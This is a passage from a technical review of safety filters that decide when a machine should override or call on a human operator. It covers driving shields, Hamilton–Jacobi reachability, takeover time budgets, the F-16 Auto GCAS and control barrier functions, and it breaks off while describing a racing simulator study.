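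In the full version of the paper, Dong and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a simulated car following another on a straight road. The rule limited acceleration and braking to 6 metres per second squared, so violations were instances of harsh driving, not collisions. The monitor gave an average of 1.70 seconds' warning with cautious simulated drivers and 1.50 with aggressive ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.45 for the simpler monitor. When the controller acted on the warnings, the average number of violations fell from 4.88 to 0.51 for cautious drivers and from 4.18 to 0.52 for aggressive ones, with little change in speed.

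The proof behind the monitor covers only paths inside the band, so there is no guarantee if the real person leaves it. Dong and colleagues trained a separate network for each type of driver, so their results don't show how well the monitor works when the model is of cautious drivers and the real driver is aggressive. The robot at the crossing would face this problem with every stranger.

### A person who takes reasonable evasive action

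Inala and colleagues allow the person to do almost anything, provided that they act to prevent an accident when it becomes necessary. They call the resulting requirement *safety modulo fault*. The designer has to name two kinds of backup action:

- a robot backup action that other people know the robot might take, such as braking gradually in a straight line;
- a set B of human backup actions, such as braking at no less than a certain rate while steering within certain limits.

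The requirement assumes that if the person can still be sure of avoiding a collision, even when the robot takes its backup action, they will avoid it. Otherwise, they take some action u_H(t) ∈ B.

A safety filter, which Inala and colleagues call a shield, then checks the robot's main controller at every time step:

1. The main controller proposes an action, and the shield calculates the state that would follow.
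2. From that state, the shield calculates everywhere the two cars could be if the robot braked and the person took any sequence of actions from B.
3. It checks that none of these possibilities includes a collision and that both cars end up at rest.
4. If the check succeeds, the robot carries out the proposed action. If it fails, the robot brakes.

Braking is available in step 4 because the previous check established that it would work. The cars start at rest, so the first check begins from a safe state, and Inala and colleagues prove that the cars then stay safe indefinitely for any person who fits the assumption. The calculation in step 2 deliberately includes more states than the cars can reach, so it may reject a safe action, but it never accepts one that could lead to a collision under the assumption.

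At the crossing, suppose B contains every way of braking that slows the car by at least 2 metres per second each second. From 10 metres per second, the approaching car needs at most 10²/(2·2) = 25 metres to stop, ignoring the driver's reaction time. The robot may pull out when the car is further away than that, since the driver could stop even if the robot braked in the middle of the road. If the car is 30 metres away and keeps its present speed, it will arrive in three seconds, while the robot is still crossing. The requirement therefore permits the robot to pull out even though this forces the driver to slow down.

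This guarantee fails if a driver is looking at a phone, or sees the robot but doesn't allow for it stopping halfway across. Inala and colleagues stress that they don't use "fault" to blame such drivers, and that the designer is responsible for choosing backup actions that reasonable people would take.

Inala and colleagues tested the shield in simulation on merging, crossing an intersection and turning left across traffic. The main controller ignored other people and drove straight for its goal. For comparison, they also tested a planner that tried to avoid collisions by assuming each person would keep moving at constant velocity. Across 100 runs with simulated people, the shielded robot never had a collision and was on average only slightly slower than the unshielded one. The constant-velocity planner was much slower and still had some collisions. The lack of collisions with the shield was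 partly due to tuning, because Inala and colleagues had made the backup actions as aggressive as possible while remaining safe with these simulated people.

Eighteen real people then drove the other car with a keyboard, with instructions to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. The shielded robot was no longer always safe. It had fewer collisions than the unshielded one, but the constant-velocity planner was somewhat safer, though slower. Inala and colleagues attribute this to the aggressive settings and suggest using data from real drivers to tune the shield more conservatively. The method would then depend on how well the data represent other people, much as a predictive model does.

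### Listing what the robot may do

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed responsibility-sensitive safety for self-driving cars in 2017. According to Inala and colleagues, it requires the designer to specify every acceptable robot action in each scenario and make sure that they are all safe. A rule for the crossing might be to enter only when the approaching car is at least 40 metres away. This forbids pulling out at 30 metres, which the shield would allow, but a driver who speeds up can still break the guarantee.

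Inala and colleagues object that nobody can write such rules for every scenario, and that the 2017 proposal formally defines acceptable actions for only a few, such as changing lanes. Their shield needs only a few backup actions, and the main controller can propose any action. But the designer still has to think about each setting. Stopping in the lane is dangerous on a motorway, so they wrote a backup action in which the robot pulls over instead. For a crossing where stopping is illegal, they wrote another in which the robot clears the crossing before braking.

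Investigators can check a robot's actions against a list of permitted ones, as they can with any explicit limit. To apply safety modulo fault, they would also have to decide whether the other driver took a suitable backup action when one became necessary.

### An operator who keeps giving the same command

The person at the crossing could instead be driving the robot car, with a program that checks their commands. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, designed such a program for operators whose goal is unknown. At each moment it simulates about 10,000 possible commands and discards those that lead to a failure within a set time. From the rest, it picks the command closest to the operator's. To simulate a command, it assumes that the operator will keep giving it:

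u_H(t+k) = u_H(t), for k = 1, …, T,

where T is the number of steps the program looks ahead.

Suppose the operator is approaching the crossing at 10 metres per second, another car is about to pass through it, and the program looks three seconds ahead. The program starts to alter the operator's command 30 metres from the crossing, because holding that speed would cause a collision. But an operator who brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs only 12.5 metres to stop, and may have been about to brake. Broad and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes rejects a command that the operator would have changed in time to stay safe.

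An unexpected command from the operator threatens safety less here than the other driver does, because the program checks each new command before the car carries it out. The program can still fail if the danger lies beyond the three seconds or if its model of the car is wrong. It can't control the other driver, so the designer still needs a separate assumption about that driver.

Broad and colleagues tested the program with 20 people, who operated a simulated balancing robot and a simulated racing car with no set task and no other traffic. Participants kept both machines safe significantly more often with the program than without it, and most preferred to have its help. With the program, some deliberately drove at the edge of what was safe or tried to make it fail, whereas they were much more cautious on their own. A model of likely human actions trained only on unassisted driving could therefore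 mispredict what the same people do once they have a safety filter.

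## How does the requirement change when intervention must come before failure?

When the car is 8 metres from the wall and driving towards it at 10 metres per second, it still satisfies g(x) ≥ 0. But if its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second each second, it needs 10²/(2·5) = 10 metres to stop, so it is already in the unsafe set. A program that waited for g to reach zero would start braking only when the car reached the wall.

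An intervention has to come while it can still help, so the requirement changes from "stay out of the failure set" to "stay out of the unsafe set". For the car, with b for the strongest available braking, the unsafe set is

{(d, v) : d < v²/(2b)}.

Engineers also call this set the backward reachable tube. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) stress in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, unlike the failure set, it depends on the dynamics. On ice, for example, braking must begin farther from the wall, even though the wall is in the same place.

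Qadri and colleagues also prove that the best policies for a task are the same under either requirement. A car that enters the unsafe set will later enter the failure set, and a car that stays out of the unsafe set never fails, because the unsafe set contains the failure set. So as long as the dynamics are known, the new requirement forbids no drive that would have ended safely. Its advantage is that a program can check the current state against the edge of the unsafe set and intervene there.

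### The safety value function

Few robots have an unsafe set as simple as the car's. The general method is to ask how small the margin would become if the controller did its best from now on. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots with different bodies, defines the answer as

V(x) = the largest value, over all policies, of the smallest g(x(t)) from now on.

This definition compares every possible policy over unlimited time, but it reduces to a calculation over a single step:

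1. The smallest margin over a whole run is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step onwards, whichever is less.
2. The margin now is g(x), and no action can change it.
3. An action u leads to the state f(x, u). The best achievable smallest margin from there is, by definition, V(f(x, u)).
4. The controller should choose the u that makes this number largest.

Together these give

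V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

which is the equation that Oh and colleagues use for their racing car. If V(x) is zero or more, some policy keeps the margin from ever going negative, so x is in the safe set. If V(x) is negative, even the best policy ends in failure, so x is in the unsafe set.

The one-second car model shows how the equation works. Let b be 5, and assume the car can brake but not accelerate. A stopped car stays where it is, so V(d, 0) = d. At 5 metres per second, full braking leads to the state (d − 5, 0), so

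V(d, 5) = min{d, d − 5} = d − 5.

At 10 metres per second, full braking leads to (d − 10, 5), so

V(d, 10) = min{d, (d − 10) − 5} = d − 15.

Braking less would leave the car closer to the wall, so full braking is the best action each time. The 15 metres is too long because the steps are so coarse. As the steps get shorter, the result approaches

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2b).

At 10 metres per second this is d − 10, so it is 2 when the car is 12 metres away and −2 when it is 8 metres away, even though g is 8 at that distance.

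For most robots, a computer has to find V numerically. It can begin with V = g and apply the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly, looking one step further ahead each round, until the values stop changing. The starting point matters because the equation also has false solutions. For example, if g never drops below −1,000, setting V to −1,000 everywhere also satisfies the equation.

The continuous-time version of the equation resembles the Hamilton–Jacobi equation of classical mechanics, so engineers call the method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The computation it requires grows quickly with the number of variables in the state. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) applied it to a small simulated vehicle with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, and used a grid of about 5.1 million points. With 100 grid points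 per variable, a six-variable state would need a trillion points. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate the function.

### What is unknown and who brakes

Suppose the engineers know only that full braking takes off between 3 and 5 metres per second each second. The actual strength is then a disturbance w, and the equation becomes

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

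The new minimum is based on w always taking its worst value. Qadri and colleagues describe this as a game in which the controller steers away from failure and the disturbance pushes towards it. For the car, the worst value is always 3, so the stopping distance grows from 10 metres to 10²/(2·3) = 16.7 metres.

The unsafe set now contains every state from which nobody can guarantee that the car will avoid failure, including some from which most runs would end well. At 12 metres, for example, the car is in the unsafe set, but it will still stop 2 metres short if the brakes turn out to be strong.

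Delay enlarges the set further. A last-resort filter does not intervene while V is positive and takes full control when V reaches zero. Borquez points out that this works only if the filter acts at that exact instant, but a real program checks the state at intervals. At 10 metres per second with a check every tenth of a second, the car travels a metre between checks. With strong brakes, if one check occurs at 10.5 metres, the filter does nothing. By the next check, the car is at 9.5 metres and can't stop in time.

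Many engineers deal with this by adding a hand-tuned margin. Borquez instead calculates the margin by finding every state from which the machine could enter the unsafe set before the next check if the driver did the worst possible thing. If the driver might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car could cover 1.02 metres in that tenth of a second and reach 10.3 metres per second, from which it needs 10.61 metres to stop. The filter should therefore act at about 11.6 metres. Borquez proves that a filter using the enlarged set never acts too late, provided that the model is right. In one simulated run with a check every 0.2 seconds, the vehicle clipped an obstacle with the ordinary filter but avoided it with the new one.

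A person's reaction time has the same effect on a larger scale. Someone who needs 1.5 seconds to start braking lets the car travel another 15 metres. To include this in V, the state needs a third number r, the reaction time still remaining, during which the person can't brake:

V(d, v, r) = d − v·r − v²/(2b).

At 10 metres per second, the car must be at least this far from the wall when the intervention begins:

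| Who brakes | Braking of 5 m/s² | Braking of 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| A program, without delay | 10 m | 16.7 m |
| A person who needs 1.5 s to react | 25 m | 31.7 m |

At 20 metres, a program could stop the car even with weak brakes, but a person who has not yet reacted could not stop it even with strong ones. If the program switches itself off at that point and calls the driver, the car goes from the safe set to the unsafe set without its position or speed changing.

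The table assumes that the car keeps its speed while the person reacts. If the car starts slowing at 2 metres per second squared when it requests a takeover, the distance falls from 25 metres to 17.7. If it might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until the person takes over, the distance rises to 39.4 metres. A handover requirement also has to specify what the machine does until the person takes over.

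### Calling a person in advance

Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, wrote such a requirement for cars that drive themselves but rely on the driver to take over occasionally. It has four parts:

- *Monitoring.* The program decides whether to call from what has happened so far, without making forecasts on the road.
- *Minimal intervention.* It avoids calling when failure is unlikely, and it avoids leaving the person in charge for longer than necessary.
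- *Prescience.* It calls at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T represents the person's response time.
- *Conditional correctness.* It drives correctly until it calls, and for T − 1 steps afterwards.

If the program calls at step t, the last condition says that

x(t + k) is not a failure, for k = 0, 1, …, T − 1,

whatever the other road users do. Li, Sadigh and colleagues quote reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds for different drivers and tasks. With half-second steps, a designer who wanted to allow for the slowest of these would set T to 5.

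Their algorithm builds the program from rules written in temporal logic. It treats driving as a game between the car and its surroundings, and first checks whether the car can obey the rules against every possible opponent. If so, the car never needs to call anyone. Otherwise the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It maps the moves by which the surroundings could force the car to break a rule.
2. It removes every situation within T − 1 moves of a failure, because a call there would come too late.
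3. It gives each remaining move a cost. The cost is lower if the surroundings have many other options, since the dangerous move is then less likely. It is higher if the move is far from any failure, since the person would have to drive for longer.
4. It finds the cheapest set of moves that lies across every route to failure.
5. The finished program calls the driver when the surroundings make one of those moves.

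In their main example, car A has to keep car B in view on a road divided into squares, and car C can pull in between them. B starts directly ahead of A, while C is behind in the next lane. With T set to 1, the algorithm produced a program that calls the driver if C moves up two squares, or moves up one while B stays put. Either case could lead to C blocking the view. C may never pull in, so some of the calls will be unnecessary.

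Li, Sadigh and colleagues prove that the resulting program meets all four conditions. The proof assumes that the car starts at least T steps from any failure and that the map contains the quickest route to each one. The costs also rely on the simplifying assumption that all moves available to the surroundings are equally likely. The model has no explicit vehicle dynamics, so it would have to represent uncertain brakes as extra moves by the surroundings.

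The guarantee covers the driver's response time but not the quality of the driving afterwards, and it ends if the driver hasn't responded after T steps. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, discuss this weakness in requirements of the form "if the assumptions hold, the system is safe". Such a requirement counts as satisfied whenever an assumption fails, so an automatically built program may do anything from then on. Their example is an air-traffic system that assumes fewer than 100 planes at a time. If a 100th arrives, the program could stop serving planes altogether without breaking its specification. In the same way, a car that had called a sleeping driver could release the brakes after T steps.

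Bloem and colleagues propose that a system should also do as well as it can when an assumption fails, and should help the other party meet the assumptions. For the car, that might mean slowing down while it waits and stopping if nobody responds. They add that designers should be sceptical of assumptions about what a human operator does.

Li, Sadigh and colleagues nevertheless prefer a program that calls on the driver to one that overrules the driver. They consider overruling unsafe because nobody can model the surroundings completely. The unconscious F-16 pilot is a counterexample, since no warning would have helped him. But if a program flew a plane into the ground because its terrain map was wrong, that would support their view.

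### Late and well-timed alerts

*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) tested how the timing of an alert to take over affects the person who responds. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, sat at a screen with a joystick while a simple autopilot kept a simulated aircraft's nose on a moving target. Fifty seconds into the run, the aircraft's dynamics changed abruptly and it began to respond with a delay. A sound then signaled the participant to take over.

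The sound came either immediately, after 1.1 seconds or after 5.5 seconds. The 1.1 seconds came from a model of how a pilot might notice trouble. The model tracks how much of the controls' range is still unused, which Eraslan and colleagues call the capacity for manoeuvre, and reacts when that reserve changes unusually fast. The table gives the averages, with lower errors being better:

| Alert after the fault | Error in following the target | Rise in error when the fault occurred | Time to react to the alert |
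|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 354 | 82 | 0.98 s |
| 1.1 s | 348 | 26 | 0.99 s |
| 5.5 s | 383 | 216 | 1.07 s |

When nobody took over, the autopilot's error was 478, so even a late handover was better than none. The two early alerts did not differ significantly in overall error. The late alert was only modestly worse on that measure, given that each average has a standard error of about 15.

The middle column shows a much larger difference, but it compares the ten seconds before the fault with the ten seconds after it. With the late alert, the failing autopilot was still flying for more than six of the ten seconds after the fault. The figure of 216 therefore mostly reflects how long the person had to wait rather than how smoothly they took over. The wait doesn't explain why an alert after 1.1 seconds did better than an immediate one. Eraslan and colleagues conclude that an instant alert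 may be unnecessary and that the remaining capacity is a better trigger.

A second test with a milder fault gives that conclusion little support. The model's alert came after 6.2 seconds and the late one after 10. The model's alert again had the lowest overall error, but the rise in error was about the same for all three alerts. Only three people took part, too few to draw a firm conclusion. In both tests the participants had practised and were expecting a sound, so their reaction times of about one second are probably close to the fastest a designer could expect.

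### How long a takeover takes

Drivers take over more slowly when they are doing something else. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on self-driving cars that ask the driver to take over. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites covers 520 cases from the literature and found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another covers 1,143 cases from four carmakers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

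With strong brakes, the car approaching the wall at 10 metres per second would have to call the driver from 37 metres away if the driver takes 2.72 seconds to respond, and from 208 metres away if the driver takes 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues report that response times are usually skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. A call timed for the average driver would therefore come too late for many others.

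Liang and colleagues report that drivers generally take over more slowly when they have more time available, so a designer who measures reactions to three-second warnings can't assume the same reactions when the warning comes ten seconds ahead. The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time, including the driver's age, fatigue and what they were doing before the request. Studies disagree about some of these factors. For example, one found that older drivers were slower, and another found no significant difference.

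Researchers call the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit, at the car's present speed, the *time budget*. Liang and colleagues propose setting it for each request:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to act. For the car and the wall, part of the buffer is the braking distance divided by speed, or v/(2b). With b = 5, this is 1 second at 10 metres per second and 3 seconds at 30. This helps to explain why one study in the review found a seven-second budget too long at 80 kilometres an hour but suitable between 100 and 130.

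The recommended buffers differ widely. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) found that drivers need at least one second. In a study cited by Liang and colleagues, keeping collisions below a chosen rate required four seconds, and the budgets recommended across their sources imply an average of six. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different roads, speeds and definitions of a good takeover.

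According to Liang and colleagues, results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, but get worse if it is too long. A driver who gets a takeover request long before anything seems wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

Some cars on the road give drivers far too little warning to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping systems couldn't handle. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Both times are about a fifth of the average takeover time.

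The machine could keep part of the control while the person gets ready. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 32 drivers in a simulator. In the urgent version, the car ahead braked as hard as possible just as the driver was asked to take over. The driver either took over completely or shared control equally with a program based on an expert's driving. With shared control, 26 drivers kept a clearly larger safety margin, measured as the shortest time to collision. Five showed little difference, and one did worse.

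Several drivers still crashed while using shared control in the urgent version. Drivers generally braked later with the program's help, perhaps because they were relying on it. Reaction times in the urgent version ranged from 0 to 3.3 seconds, even though all participants were between 22 and 34 years old. At 10 metres per second, that 3.3-second range corresponds to 33 metres of road.

### Robots that ask for help

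A stationary robot arm can often wait for help in a way that a moving car can't. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, designed their rule for robots of this kind. The robot asks for a person if either

novelty(x) > δ or risk(x, u) > β,

where δ and β are thresholds. To estimate novelty, the program trains several policies on different samples of the same demonstrations and measures how much their proposed actions disagree. Wide disagreement suggests that the demonstrations contained nothing similar. Risk is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task, with success counting for less the longer it takes.

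The robot needs both a novelty test and a risk test because a familiar situation can still be difficult. In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The ring could get stuck against the cylinder's side in a position the robot had encountered many times. When the trained robot could request help, it succeeded in all 20 trials with both tests, 18 with only the novelty test and 12 with only the risk test.

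The thresholds are calculated from a budget for the person's attention. If the budget is 1 per cent, each threshold is set so that 1 per cent of the states the robot has already visited would exceed it. The rule for returning control to the robot is stricter. The robot resumes only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its estimated risk is below the median for earlier states. This prevents control from switching back and forth near a single threshold.

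In the ten-person study, each participant supervised three robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and asked for help 7.9 times. With the next best method that also let the robots decide when to ask, they completed 5.1 tasks and asked 10 times. The robots also completed 5.1 tasks when participants watched all three and decided when to step in, even though the participants had no memory game to distract them. Well-chosen requests can evidently work better than constant supervision, at least when one person supervises several robots.

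The rule is a poor substitute for an advance-warning requirement, though. It estimates whether the robot will finish its task, and a robot can finish a task while hurting someone. It also has no equivalent of T. A robot that asked for help while the participant was busy stood idle, which is harmless when the task is to put a ring on a cylinder but not when the robot is a car in traffic.

Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the attention budget at night, when fewer people are available. That is reasonable if a missed request only leaves a task unfinished. If it could lead to an injury, the number of requests should depend on the danger, and the robot should stop working when nobody is there to answer.

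### Judging an intervention made before failure

An observer can see whether a car has hit a wall, but judging whether somebody should have braked at 12 metres requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. If a program brakes there and the car stops safely, the recording shows no failure, whether the program prevented a crash or interfered needlessly with a driver who was about to brake. Because the program intervened, the observer cannot see what the driver would have done.

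A run that ends safely can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a car at 10 metres per second calls its driver 25 metres from a wall, and the driver reacts in 0.8 seconds. The car stops 7 metres short of the wall with strong brakes, and only 0.3 metres short with weak ones. A driver who took two seconds to react would need 30 metres even with strong brakes, and would crash. The safe stop shows that 25 metres was enough warning for the first driver, but not that it is enough for everyone.

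A crash after a timely call shows that something in the prediction was wrong. An investigator couldn't tell what from the car's final position alone, and would need to know when the driver pressed the pedal and how quickly the car slowed. The assumption about people was wrong if the driver took longer than 1.5 seconds to press the pedal, and the assumption about the brakes was wrong if the car lost less than 3 metres per second each second.

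The program of Li, Sadigh and colleagues calls the driver only after specific, observable moves, so anyone can check from a recording whether car C moved up two squares and whether the call followed. The program still relies on prediction, because a calculation of what C could do next determined which moves are on the list. If the list omits a dangerous move, the program will not call the driver when C makes that move, even if it follows the list perfectly.

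An engineer can therefore test an early intervention only by testing the prediction behind it. Some parts of the prediction can be measured directly, such as braking strength on different surfaces and the reaction times of many drivers. Testing other parts requires rerunning the situation without the intervention, which is easy in a simulator but usually unacceptable with a real car and wall. The simulator needs a model of the brakes and the driver, and if it uses the same wrong values as the program, it will also predict that 25 metres was enough.

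## When is an override too early or too strong?

A safety filter must keep the system out of the unsafe set without intervening when the operator needs no help. An override comes too early if the operator would still have acted in time, and it is too strong if a smaller change to the command would have been enough. For example, a filter that braked fully whenever a car came within 100 metres of a wall would prevent every crash into the wall, but it would also make it impossible to park the car in a garage.

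### Do no harm, do not interfere

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the program that recovered the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016. Hobbs and colleagues list its main requirements in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere, and, last, prevent collisions, even though that is the system's purpose.

Under "do no harm", Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed or if the aircraft is refuelling in the air or flying too slowly. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. Under "do not interfere", the system must stay inactive during landings, because the pilot intends to approach the ground. The pilot can turn it off, or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying.

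The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to an open-source version, explains the order. If the system can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it should do nothing, because a mistaken recovery could fly the aircraft into the ground. Needless recoveries are also dangerous, since they can distract or disorient the pilot. If a system keeps interrupting, pilots will turn it off and lose its protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected a single false recovery to be enough to make pilots turn the system off.

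Pilots of small civilian aircraft often ignore or disable collision-avoidance systems that give too many needless alerts, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) report in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the US aviation regulator. They call it a nuisance when the system acts early but the pilot could safely leave it alone, and a hazard when the pilot has to step in to prevent an accident that the system would otherwise cause.

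### How late an override should be

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the F-16's wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It ends the recovery as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

Engineers judged whether a recovery was too early by its *time available*, which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground and increases the earlier the recovery starts. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rated its timing and their own anxiety. From these results, the engineers classed a recovery as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot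 would already have acted.

For the car approaching the wall, the equivalent is

time available = (d − v²/(2b)) / v.

If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second each second, the time available is 1.5 seconds at 25 metres and zero at 10 metres. If drivers had the same tolerance as those pilots, which would need testing, an override would have to begin between these two distances.

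Uncertain dynamics make this window narrower. If full braking might reduce speed by only 3 metres per second each second, the filter has to act at least 16.7 metres away, which is still inside the window. If it might reduce speed by less than 2, the filter has to act more than 25 metres away, and an alert driver will find the override premature whenever the brakes turn out to be strong. No trigger distance then satisfies both halves of the requirement, so the engineers must find out more about the brakes or accept that some overrides will come too early or too late.

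A stronger recovery widens the window. LeClair and colleagues explain that a hard pull-up lets a fighter get closer to the terrain before the system has to act, which reduces needless recoveries. Autopilots in civilian aircraft generally command less than 2 g. Supporting the aircraft's weight takes 1 g, so at the bottom of a dive a 5 g pull leaves 4 g to curve the path upwards, while a 2 g pull leaves 1 g. At the same speed, the 2 g pull follows a curve with four times the radius.

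Slower aircraft can compensate by turning. The FAA VAIL Project describes a version with three possible recoveries: a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. LeClair and colleagues tested a system with several escape paths on 53 flights, and the results suggested that civilian aircraft may need less force than engineers had thought.

### The record in service

Before Auto GCAS, many F-16 pilots died by flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 such crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

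The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. A later count in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

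Counting a save requires judging what would have happened otherwise, which is fairly easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive but harder when the pilot was distracted. The counts are also evidence mainly for the third requirement, because they leave out recoveries the pilot didn't need.

Auto GCAS must stay inactive when a supporting subsystem fails, which leaves some pilots unprotected. The designers accepted this so that the system would do no harm. According to AFRL, Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain map. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* describes a fatal crash in a Michigan forest in December 2020, on a night flight during which the pilot had lost reliable GPS. The crash counts as a failure of Auto GCAS only if the aircraft had the system and it was working.

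Other air forces are still adopting such systems. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*, a Hebrew newspaper report from December 2026, describes an Israeli contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip the country's F-16s with one. The system takes control before a crash, even if the pilot is unconscious.

### Switching and gradual correction

Auto GCAS resembles a last-resort filter, which intervenes only when the safety value V reaches zero. It then takes the action that maximizes the smallest future margin. This gives the operator the most freedom, but the change of control can be abrupt. The override also does not depend on what the operator was doing, so a driver who is already braking at nearly full strength and steering carefully still loses control of both the brakes and the wheel.

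A filter can also switch on and off too rapidly. Suppose it brakes, V rises slightly above zero, and it returns control to a driver who is still accelerating. It will have to brake again almost immediately. Hobbs and colleagues note that this switching can wear out equipment and make the ride unpleasant. A *latched* filter, such as Auto GCAS, avoids the problem by keeping control until the system meets a separate condition for release.

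A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. It is a function h that is zero or more only in states that haven't failed, and from which some action can always satisfy

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, h may lose at most a tenth of its value in one step. Of all the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the operator's command. If the command already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing.

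Distance alone doesn't work as h for the car. At 8 metres from the wall and 10 metres per second, the car will get almost a metre closer in the next tenth of a second even under full braking. With α = 0.1, the filter allows it to get only 0.8 metres closer, so no action satisfies the filter. A suitable h must account for the braking distance. Engineers who construct h by hand often get a function that covers only part of the safe set, and the filter then keeps the operator out of states that are safe.

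### A rule that does not need the equations of motion

Oh and colleagues avoided this loss by using V itself as the barrier function. They write γ for 1 − α, the share of the safety value that must remain after each step:

V(f(x, u)) ≥ γV(x), with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

A program needs the dynamics f to check this condition. Without equations for their racing simulator, they used Q(x, u), the smallest margin that results from taking action u now and the best possible actions afterwards:

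Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u)) }.

A neural network can learn Q from the results of many drives. It can then give the value of a proposed action without predicting the next state. The condition on Q follows in three steps:

1. Since Q is the smaller of two numbers, Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x) is true exactly when g(x) ≥ γV(x) and V(f(x, u)) ≥ γV(x) are both true.
2. The first of these is always true in the safe set. The smallest margin from now on can't be larger than the present margin, so g(x) ≥ V(x). And V(x) ≥ γV(x), because V(x) isn't negative there and γ is less than 1.
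3. Only V(f(x, u)) ≥ γV(x) remains, which is the original barrier condition.

The filter can therefore use the rule

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x).

From any state x in the safe set, some action satisfies Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x), because the best action has Q(x, u) = V(x). The next state is also in the safe set, since its value is at least γV(x), which is not negative. The same holds at every later step, so after n steps at least γⁿ of the original value remains. With γ = 0.9, the safety value can shrink by at most a tenth per step, so at least about 35 per cent remains after ten steps.

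The choice of γ determines how early the filter acts. Suppose the car approaches the wall at 10 metres per second, the brakes are strong, and the filter checks every tenth of a second. Without braking, V falls by one metre per check. With γ = 0.9, this is allowed as long as a tenth of V is at least one metre, so the filter begins to brake when V drops below 10 metres, which is 20 metres from the wall. For other values of γ:

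| γ | Distance from the wall when braking begins | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 m | 0.1 s |
| 0.7 | 13.3 m | 0.33 s |
| 0.9 | 20 m | 1 s |
| 0.95 | 30 m | 2 s |

The last setting would be too early under the pilots' 1.5-second limit. In this example, the time available is the interval between checks divided by 1 − γ, so knowing γ is of little use without also knowing the interval.

The smooth filter's first corrections are small. With γ = 0.9, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has to decelerate at only about 0.5 m/s² when it is 19 metres from the wall. At 15 metres, it has to decelerate at about 2.5 m/s², half its maximum braking. A last-resort filter would do nothing at either distance and would brake fully at 10 metres. A skilled driver who planned to brake hard at 12 metres would therefore never notice the last-resort filter, but the smooth filter would interfere from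 20 metres onwards.

A value of γ very close to 1 makes the filter too strong, because the driver can still park close to the wall but only very slowly. With γ = 0.99, reducing V from 10 metres to 1 metre takes at least 23 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for γ = 0.9.

### The racing study

Oh and colleagues, from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, compared the two kinds of filter in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa. The 83 participants drove a powerful car around the Silverstone circuit with one slower opponent to overtake. They were unpaid volunteers from the university community, and most had driving experience but none in racing. The researchers divided them into three groups with similar experience:

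- 29 people drove with the smooth filter;
- 29 drove with the last-resort filter;
- 25 drove without a filter.

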